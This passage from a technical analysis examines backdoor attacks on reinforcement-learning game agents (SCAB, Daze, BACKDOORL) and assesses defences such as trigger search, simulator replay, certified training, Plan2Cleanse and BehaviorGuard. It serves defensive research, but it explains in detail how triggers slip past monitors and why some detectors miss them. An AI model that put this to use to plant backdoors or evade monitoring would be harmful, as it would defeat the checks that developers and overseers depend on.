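SCAB's concessions are easy to recognize when they happen. According to Liu and colleagues, the Pong agent avoids the ball, the Surround agent steers into the nearest wall, and the Boxing agent stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the response will find it hard to make the agent concede.

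A tester doesn't need to know the trigger, because the supplied agent shows it without prompting. At a TIP of 3%, it begins a new one about every 40 steps if its partner doesn't comply. The tester only has to produce the right response, and a partner that moves at random will eventually do so by chance:

| Game | Effective moves | Length of response | Triggers per completed response | Steps of play |
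|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | 4 | 81 | 3,200 |
| Surround | 5 | 4 | 625 | 25,000 |
| Surround | 5 | 8 | 390,625 | 16 million |

These are averages. Playing three times as long gives the tester about a 95% chance of seeing at least one completed response. In Pong, that is roughly 10,000 steps, or two games between trained players.

A scripted partner would be much faster if the response repeats a single move. Suppose that it picks a move at random, holds it for eight steps and then picks again. In Pong, the chance that the four steps after a trigger all contain the right move is

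$$\frac{5}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The first term covers responses that fall within one block of eight steps, and the second covers those that span two blocks. In Surround, the same script would complete a four-step response after one trigger in seven and an eight-step response after one in 17. Random play would complete the eight-step response after one trigger in 390,625.

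Repeated moves are worth testing first because they make the most effective backdoors. In Liu and colleagues' Pong tests with three-step patterns, the success rate was 62% to 67% when victims learned to repeat one move, but 22% to 24% when they learned a mixed response such as down-up-down. An attacker could evade the script by choosing an irregular response, but the backdoor would be less reliable.

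A longer response would slow both a random tester and the victim's learning, for the same reason. However, the victim has many more steps in which to try.

A test partner that plays badly may not give the Pong agent many balls to avoid. Alternating the script with competent play would help, as would using saved copies of the victim from different stages of training. The saved copies could also expose an agent that behaves honestly against beginners and so passes a test against random players. However, such an agent would miss the stage at which a SCAB victim first discovers the response.

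One strange loss doesn't prove an attack, since benign agents have weaknesses too. If the game allows saved positions, the tester can return to the moment just after the suspected trigger and continue twice, once with the learner's response and once without it. An agent that repeatedly loses only after that response is either malicious or too flawed to train against.

### Searching the training record

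Once training begins, the developer can look for the same pattern in ordinary games. The developer's record contains both players' moves, so a detector like SCAB's is unnecessary. A million steps against a Pong agent with a TIP of 3% would include about 25,000 triggers and, even if the victim never learned anything, about 300 chance responses that led to a concession.

The strongest sign would be a bad move that is rewarded. A Pong player who stands still for four steps should lose points on average. If standing still instead gains points whenever the opponent has just paused, something is wrong. The defender has to compare similar positions, because standing still is sometimes good play. The prediction of the victim's value network should also jump as soon as the victim completes the response, which gives the defender a second sign to check.

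With three moves, there are 81 possible four-step triggers and 81 four-step responses, which gives a manageable 6,561 pairs to compare. For eight-step sequences there are about 43 million pairs, and many would look suspicious by chance. Starting with repeated moves would again keep the search small. In games with continuous actions, the developer would first have to group similar movements.

### Replaying a simulator

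Daze leaves different evidence because the simulator's next state sometimes doesn't match the agent's action. A developer could set a suspect simulator and a trusted one to the same state, give both the same action and compare the results. Comparing one step at a time matters because small differences in the physics can grow over a long run until even two untampered simulators disagree.

This test needs little data. At Daze's lowest main setting, a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one trigger appears within 1,000 steps is

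$$1 - 0.997^{1000} \approx 95\%$$

Rathbun and colleagues trained their victim agents for between 2 million and 40 million steps, so the test would add almost nothing to the computation needed for training. A developer with a trusted simulator might prefer to train in it, but a simulator that is too slow for training may still be fast enough for a few thousand comparisons.

A developer without a second simulator can repeat an action from the same state and compare the results. A simulator without randomness should give the same result each time, whereas Daze's random moves would make the results differ. Daze also returns an unchanged state when the agent obeys the trigger. This would stand out if a robot were travelling at speed, because it can't be in exactly the same place one step later.

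Randomness that developers add on purpose makes all of these comparisons harder, because Daze's marks and random moves can look like part of it. Rathbun and colleagues expect defenders will need new methods to connect the trigger, the random moves and the target action without too many false alarms.

Finding the trigger is harder than collecting enough data. If legitimate randomness replaces one action in 20, ten mismatches in a row after the same mark would occur by chance about once in 10 trillion tries. But the developer first has to notice that mark among the shadows, sensor faults and background objects that the simulator also varies.

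A simpler approach would be to switch off the supplier's randomness and add variation through the developer's own code. The developer would then need to explain any remaining mismatch. If the supplier's randomness can't be switched off, Rathbun and colleagues' advice to use a simulator with open or in-house code becomes more important. They say inspecting the code can help but isn't infallible.

### Using several partners or trusted parts

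Training against agents from several suppliers could weaken a backdoor if honest partners often show the trigger by accident. In the invented Pong example, complying with the trigger stopped being worthwhile once fewer than about 34% of apparent triggers led to a reward.

Liu and colleagues' Surround results allow a rough estimate of that share for a mixed group. Their trigger was four steps without an action, and a trained victim happened to make the same sequence at a rate of 0.7% against a normal opponent. If honest opponents pause as often, and the malicious agent shows a deliberate trigger every 40 steps, the share of triggers that pay is

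$$\frac{2.5f}{2.5f + 0.7}$$

where $f$ is the share of games that the malicious agent plays. With five partners, 42% of triggers would pay, so the victim could still gain by complying. With ten, the share would be 26%, which is below the level in the Pong example.

A rarer trigger would defeat this protection. The victims paused for eight steps at a rate of 0.09%, so even with ten partners, roughly 70% of such pauses would be deliberate. The partners also have to be independent of each other. One attacker could publish agents under several names, or different suppliers could adapt the same malicious original. Signatures and build records would help here.

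Developers can train their own partners instead of using supplied ones. Liu and colleagues produced the normal policy inside SCAB's agent by training ten policies against one another from scratch and keeping the best. A developer could do the same, but would have to train ten policies instead of downloading one. Self-play, in which the victim trains against copies of itself, takes less compute.

The developer could train a second agent to compare with the first, but this helps only if every part of the second agent's training is trustworthy, since a tampered library would implant the backdoor again. The second agent may well be weaker, for example because its training partners are weaker, but it could still show whether standing still after an opponent's pause is normal in the game. If the second agent is just as strong, the developer can deploy it instead.

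### Certified training

A certified defence proves a limit on the damage an attacker can do by tampering with a limited amount of data, however they alter it. *COPA* (2022) introduced such guarantees for general offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of play. Liu, Cullen and three colleagues, who also created SCAB, extended them to continuous actions and to environments with randomness in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

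Their method adds random noise to every update during training, so that no small group of episodes can have much influence on the result. It trains 50 policies in this way. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, the policy $\tilde\pi$ from tampered data satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\left(J(\pi) - b\delta\right)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return without tampering. The number $\epsilon$ limits how much the tampering can change the probability of any training result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. With $\epsilon = 0.69$ and a negligible $\delta$, the policy keeps at least half of its expected return.

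In the Atari game Freeway, this guarantee held with up to 7.17% of the episodes poisoned (70 of 976). In Breakout, it held with up to 2.05% poisoned (75 of 3,648). The noise also makes the agent perform worse even without tampering. At the highest noise level, the return of DQN agents fell from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385.4 to 268.4 in Breakout. The return of agents trained with another algorithm, C51, fell from 389.3 to 102.7 in Breakout.

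SCAB is far outside these limits, even apart from the fact that its victims learn while they play. A clean Boxing episode in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted 541 steps on average. At a TIP of 3%, the chance that an episode of that length contains no trigger is

$$0.97^{541} \approx 7 \times 10^{-8}$$

so practically every episode against the supplied agent counts as poisoned. To affect less than 7.17% of them, the attacker would have to reduce the TIP to about 0.014%.

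Counting poisoned steps instead of episodes doesn't solve the problem. The guarantee for steps assumes that the attacker edits a finished record, where one change leaves the rest of the game intact, but SCAB's moves alter everything after them. The limit is also much too low. It is about ten times the episode limit, which in Freeway would be around 700 of the 2 million steps, or 0.035%. SCAB's trigger moves alone can take up nearly 10% of a game.

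A guarantee about ordinary return also can't rule out a backdoor, which may leave ordinary return unchanged. The same paper offers a second guarantee for the agent's action in a particular state. If it holds in a state that contains the trigger, the tampering can't have changed what the agent does there. In Breakout, the DQN agents with the most noise could tolerate an average of 17 poisoned episodes per state, or about 0.5% of the data.

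Certified training might become useful if the training data came from games with many partners. A developer could record the same number of games against each of 14 agents from separate suppliers, then train the victim on the recordings. If one supplier were malicious, it would have influenced 7.1% of the episodes, however often its agent showed a trigger. That is just within the limit for Freeway. This assumes that the player in the recorded games doesn't learn from its partners during recording. Breakout's limit of 2.05% would require 49 suppliers.

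## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

A developer who has a backdoored agent can train it further, search for the trigger, or watch the agent for suspicious behaviour while it plays. When Liu and colleagues trained a SCAB victim further, most of the backdoor survived. Two newer methods worked well against BACKDOORL, whose trigger also consists of moves, but a BACKDOORL victim fails far more visibly than a SCAB victim.

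### Further training against honest players

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Surround victim that used PPO with an LSTM, having it play normal opponents who don't reward the backdoor action:

| Extra training steps | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | Return, 5% trigger proportion | Return, 30% trigger proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
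| 89,600 | 72.3% | 9.6 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| 115,200 | 71.7% | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 8.7 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning removed a larger share of the loss caused by the backdoor when the opponent used the trigger less often. At a trigger proportion of 5%, the victim lost 2.0 points per game to the backdoor before fine-tuning and 0.7 afterwards. At 30%, the loss fell from 8.3 points to 6.3.

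Longer training might remove more of the backdoor. Trigger success barely changed over the last 25,600 steps, which looks like a plateau, but the whole run of 128,000 steps covers only about 100 games of Surround. If success kept falling at its average rate, it would reach zero after roughly 780,000 steps. A run of one or two million steps would show whether the plateau is real and would take modest compute.

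Progress is probably slow because honest players seldom show the trigger. If they pause for four steps as often as a trained Surround victim did (0.7%), the whole run contained about 900 accidental triggers. Most of these would have done the victim little harm. Even an opponent that timed its triggers well gained only about 0.13 points from each one, so the victim would have gained little by changing its response.

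Liu and colleagues compare fine-tuning to lowering the TIP, and point out that SCAB still works when the TIP is low. The comparison is imperfect because the supplied agent still rewards every correct response at a low TIP, whereas nobody rewards the response during fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues had found something similar with BACKDOORL. They recorded 1,000 normal games per environment and trained each victim on them for 200 epochs. Yu and colleagues later retrained BACKDOORL victims using PPO. The table shows how much of the drop in the victim's winning rate each team reversed:

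| Game | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58% | 60% |
| Sumo | 67% | 70% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 21% | 31% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | −13% | Not tested |

The close agreement suggests that partial recovery is typical for this attack. In the humanoid race, fine-tuning made the victim worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the winning rates by no more than about 1%. But if those epochs reused the same 1,000 games, they added no new examples of the trigger, so the result is weak evidence of what more games would do.

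A developer who knew the trigger could deliberately show it during fine-tuning and never reward the agent's response to it. Showing it once every 40 steps would give 3,200 triggers in 128,000 steps, and the developer could choose moments when the response lowers the agent's reward. Clean training can't correct the response this way if the trigger never appears, as Boisvert and colleagues showed with language-model agents.

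### Older defences and their assumptions

In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed cleaning each observation before it reaches the agent. The developer records play without triggers and finds the patterns that make up those observations. The defence then rebuilds every new observation from these patterns alone (a projection onto a "safe subspace"), which should remove a patch that never appears in ordinary play. SCAB's trigger, a paddle standing still, would survive because it also appears in ordinary play. The method also fails if the developer records the supposedly clean play in a simulator that adds the trigger.

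Tests of projection have given conflicting results, even when the trigger is a visible patch. In Chen and colleagues' Pong tests, where each game ended after one point, projection raised a triggered agent's average score from 0.03 to 0.97 out of 1. In Yu and colleagues' Breakout tests, projection reduced the return without a trigger from 445 to 212, and the return with a trigger recovered only to 221. The two teams used different attacks and game lengths. Vyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which projection failed against subtler triggers.

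BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) are designed to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent to ignore it. This is easiest when the trigger is one fixed change to the observation. A trigger such as a pause in Pong is harder to reconstruct because its appearance varies with the positions of the paddles and the ball.

Both methods nevertheless worked fairly well against BACKDOORL in Yu and colleagues' tests. This may be because an agent in those robot games observes its opponent's joint positions as numbers, so a small change to the numbers can imitate the trigger. Reconstructing a pause from Atari images could be much harder. SHINE's results in general are also in some doubt, because Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce them in Atari games, even with the official code and help from SHINE's first author.

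PolicyCleanse (2023) was designed for backdoors triggered by an opponent's moves. It trains an opponent to reduce the suspect agent's reward, looks for abnormally low rewards, and then fine-tunes the suspect against the moves that caused them. This assumes that the trigger clearly lowers the agent's reward. That is true of BACKDOORL, whose victim starts trying to lose, but a SCAB victim stands still for four steps and then resumes play, often without losing a point.

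Some attacks evade these defences even when the trigger is a change to the observation. In *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker waits until the victim's ordinary performance has stopped improving. The attacker then finds the one number in the observation that most influences the victim's actions, and calculates which value within the environment's normal limits will best produce the target action. Li and colleagues report that these triggers resist common methods of detection and removal. The attacker has to alter the victim's observations and rewards, which requires much more access than SCAB does.

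InfrectroRL, which edits the finished network, also defeated BIRD and SHINE. After treatment with SHINE, an agent with a TrojDRL backdoor averaged 20.9 points in triggered games of Pong, while one with an InfrectroRL backdoor averaged −20.4. In Breakout, the scores were 330 and 5. In Space Invaders, BIRD partly restored the InfrectroRL agent, which averaged 264 points, compared with roughly 600 for a normal agent. Vyas and colleagues conclude that defenders should examine activity inside the network instead of relying on observations.

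### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for sequences of opponent's moves that make a suspect agent do badly. It needs a simulator but no access to the agent's weights. If $b_1, \dots, b_T$ are the opponent's moves and $r_t$ is the suspect's reward, each sequence gets the score

$$\text{Score}(b_1,\dots,b_T) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t\right]$$

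so the worst outcome for the suspect gets the highest score.

Plan2Cleanse searches for sequences of moves that make the suspect agent fail. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, because trying sequences at random would waste most of the effort. Each branch of the tree is a possible next move. The method simulates a move, lets the suspect respond, and records the outcome, then uses more of its remaining tries on the branches where the suspect did worst. When movements are continuous, it sometimes tries an entirely new one and otherwise picks one close to the most damaging so far. It replays a promising sequence to check that the suspect fails reliably.

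Chen and colleagues tested this on robot races and on a simulated wireless network, where a phone's signals served as the trigger. They ran 500 searches per setting, each lasting up to 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share that found at least one trigger:

| Setting | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant race | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
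| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger works moderately often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The result for ants is less impressive because random movements also found a trigger in more than half of the searches. The humanoid result is stronger, though the test counted any sequence that made the robot fall, even if it didn't match the planted trigger. The search found no triggers in clean agents, and the sequences it found were closer to the planted trigger than ordinary movements were, by about 30% for humanoids and 20% for ants. Both findings suggest that the search was finding real backdoors.

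Plan2Cleanse can also protect an agent during play. When an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, the defence simulates several possible responses and replaces the agent's choice with the most promising one. These are the winning rates when the opponent used the trigger:

| Agent | Humanoid race | Ant race |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with PolicyCleanse | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Backdoored, with Plan2Cleanse | 53.3% | 31.3% |

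Without a defence, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its races, while a clean one won 47.0%. The defended humanoid did better than the clean one, probably because its planner looks ahead in a simulator, which would help any agent. Giving the clean agent the same planner would make the comparison fairer. Each intervention in the robot races takes about 2,000 simulated steps, which could be too slow for a real robot. Interventions in the wireless network took only 50 steps, which a desktop computer completed in about 26 milliseconds.

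BACKDOORL's method produced all the agents with move-based triggers in these tests. Chen and colleagues mention SCAB but don't test it. The wireless network results suggest that the search might also find SCAB's backdoors, since they show it can find triggers that work only occasionally.

A more serious obstacle is that each SCAB response loses the agent little reward. At a trigger proportion of 5%, LSTM victims lose about 0.08 points per trigger in Pong, 0.13 in Surround and 1.1 in Boxing. These estimates divide the victims' losses by the approximate number of triggers per game, based on the length of a clean game. A search that scores sequences by lost reward could easily miss such a small effect in Pong or Surround. It could also pick out ordinary weaknesses that lose the agent more reward.

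### Trying every short trigger

For SCAB, checking the victim's moves would make more sense than checking its score, because the attacker wants one particular response. In Surround, that response was four idle steps. The victim produced it after 83.2% of triggers, compared with a rate of 0.7% against a normal opponent. A tester who plays the right trigger 20 times should therefore see the response about 17 times.

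The tester doesn't know the trigger, but short ones are few enough to try them all. With $m$ possible moves and a trigger of length $h$, there are $m^h$ sequences. Suppose that the tester tries each one 20 times and watches the suspect for as many steps as the trigger lasts:

| Game | Useful moves | Trigger length | Possible triggers | Steps of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3 | 4 | 81 | 13,000 |
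| Surround | 5 | 4 | 625 | 100,000 |
| Surround | 5 | 8 | 390,625 | 125 million |

Testing every four-step trigger would take two or three games of Pong, or about 80 games of Surround. Testing every eight-step trigger would take about three times as many steps as the longest training run in the Daze experiments.

A Pong victim that responds to a third of triggers is harder to recognize, because a good player often stands still anyway. The tester can restart from the same saved position several times, change only the opponent's moves, and see whether the victim's response changes. Some differences will be due to chance, so the tester should repeat the most suspicious results from new positions.

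As with responses, it makes sense to start with triggers that repeat one move. There are only three in Pong and five in Surround, however long the trigger is. When Liu and colleagues tested three-step triggers in Pong, those that repeated one move had success rates of 40% to 65%, while the two irregular triggers they list reached only 14.5%. The exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that irregular triggers, like irregular responses, make the backdoor less reliable.

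Exhaustive search becomes less practical when the trigger involves more than one player. Liu and colleagues describe triggers in which two attackers make a particular combination of moves. If each has three useful moves, there are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ combinations over four steps, compared with 81 for one attacker. With continuous movements, the tester can't list every trigger and would need a guided search like Plan2Cleanse, preferably one that looks for a consistent response as well as lost reward.

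### Watching for drift in the agent's choices

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues also published in May 2026, doesn't search for a trigger. It monitors the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions and compares them with normal play. For each action $k$, it measures how many standard deviations the probability at step $t$, written $P_k(t)$, lies from its average in clean play:

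$$z_k(t) = \frac{P_k(t) - m_k}{s_k + \epsilon}$$

Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $K$ possible actions, the Behavioral Drift Score is half the sum of the squares:

$$D(t) = \frac{z_1(t)^2 + \dots + z_K(t)^2}{2}$$ The further the probabilities are from their usual values, the higher the score.

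BehaviorGuard checks an agent for a backdoor by combining the agent's average score over a run with the share of steps that have unusual scores. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the level that 95% of clean runs stay below, so about one clean run in 20 will cause a false alarm.

Competitive games need an additional measure because an agent's choices also depend on its opponent. Drift scores varied less for BACKDOORL victims than for clean agents, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues saw in single-player Atari games. They therefore added a measure of how abruptly the pattern of scores changes from step to step. In You Shall Not Pass, this raised the detection rate from 52% to 92% at a 1% false-positive rate.

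During play, BehaviorGuard intervenes only after five consecutive steps with high drift scores. It then replaces the agent's action half the time with the one that was most common at the same time step in clean play. The winning rates against BACKDOORL were:

| Game | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
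| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost wins, but its lead over SHINE was small in the first two games. It had a clearer advantage in computing time, needing 35 minutes in total for Atari tests that included 1,000 games, while SHINE needed 6.75 hours. Against a backdoor that kept its rewards within the normal range, BehaviorGuard fully restored the agent's performance, while SHINE recovered 72% of the loss.

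It is unclear how the formula applies to the robot games in the table. The formula needs a list of separate actions, but these robots choose continuous movements, and Yu and colleagues leave an extension to continuous actions for future work. SCAB's Atari games fit the formula better, but Yu and colleagues didn't test BehaviorGuard on SCAB.

BehaviorGuard's default settings would probably not stop SCAB. BehaviorGuard acts only after five suspicious steps in a row, and SCAB's response usually lasts four, so the response would end first unless neighbouring steps also had high scores. A developer could set BehaviorGuard to act after a single suspicious step, but about 5% of ordinary steps exceed the alarm level, so it would then replace roughly 2.5% of the agent's normal actions.

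A pause may not even look suspicious. Take an invented Pong agent that is always certain of its choice, and that stands still on 40% of steps, moves up on 30% and moves down on 30%. Leaving out $\epsilon$, its drift scores are

$$\text{still}:\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1.50+0.43+0.43)\approx 1.18, \qquad \text{up or down}:\; \tfrac{1}{2}(2.33+0.67+0.43)\approx 1.71$$

A backdoored pause would therefore get a lower score than an ordinary movement. The formula compares each choice with an average over the whole game, so it doesn't account for whether standing still makes sense when the ball is approaching. The replacement action has a similar problem, because the most common action at step 300 of earlier games may be wrong for the ball's current position.

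BehaviorGuard also needs examples of clean play. A developer could record a suspect agent playing trusted opponents, who would seldom show SCAB's trigger, and use those games to calibrate the monitor. But to determine whether the agent has a backdoor, the developer needs clean agents for comparison, and a developer who has only trained against the malicious opponent has none. New opponents or an updated policy can also change normal play enough to require recalibration.

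Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who deliberately minimize drift. SCAB's attacker doesn't run the victim's training and so can't directly penalize drift, but can still choose a response that is common in ordinary play, such as standing still. Liu and colleagues report that, against a normal opponent, their Surround victim chose actions in nearly the same overall proportions as a normal player.

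### When the simulator is malicious

Neither method's published tests include Daze, but part of Plan2Cleanse could help against it. For triggers added to the screen image, Plan2Cleanse divides the image into 49 squares and covers one at a time. If only one of the squares changes the agent's action when covered, that square may contain the trigger. In a test with a checkerboard patch, this method identified the correct square in 60 of the 64 frames that met the condition.

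In that test, the trigger appeared on 10% of 1,000 frames. In Daze's main Atari experiments, it appeared on only 0.3% of steps, so a developer would need about 33,000 frames to see it as many times. That is still far fewer frames than training uses. The check also works on frames from a malicious simulator, because it only requires knowing which action the agent would choose on each frame.

Searching for lost reward inside that simulator would be much less useful, because Daze discards the backdoor action during training and an agent that obeys the trigger doesn't appear to fail. Plan2Cleanse's replacement step could even reinforce the attack. If the malicious simulator treated planned moves like training moves, it would make the backdoor action look safe and punish the alternatives, and the planner would recommend the action the attacker wanted.
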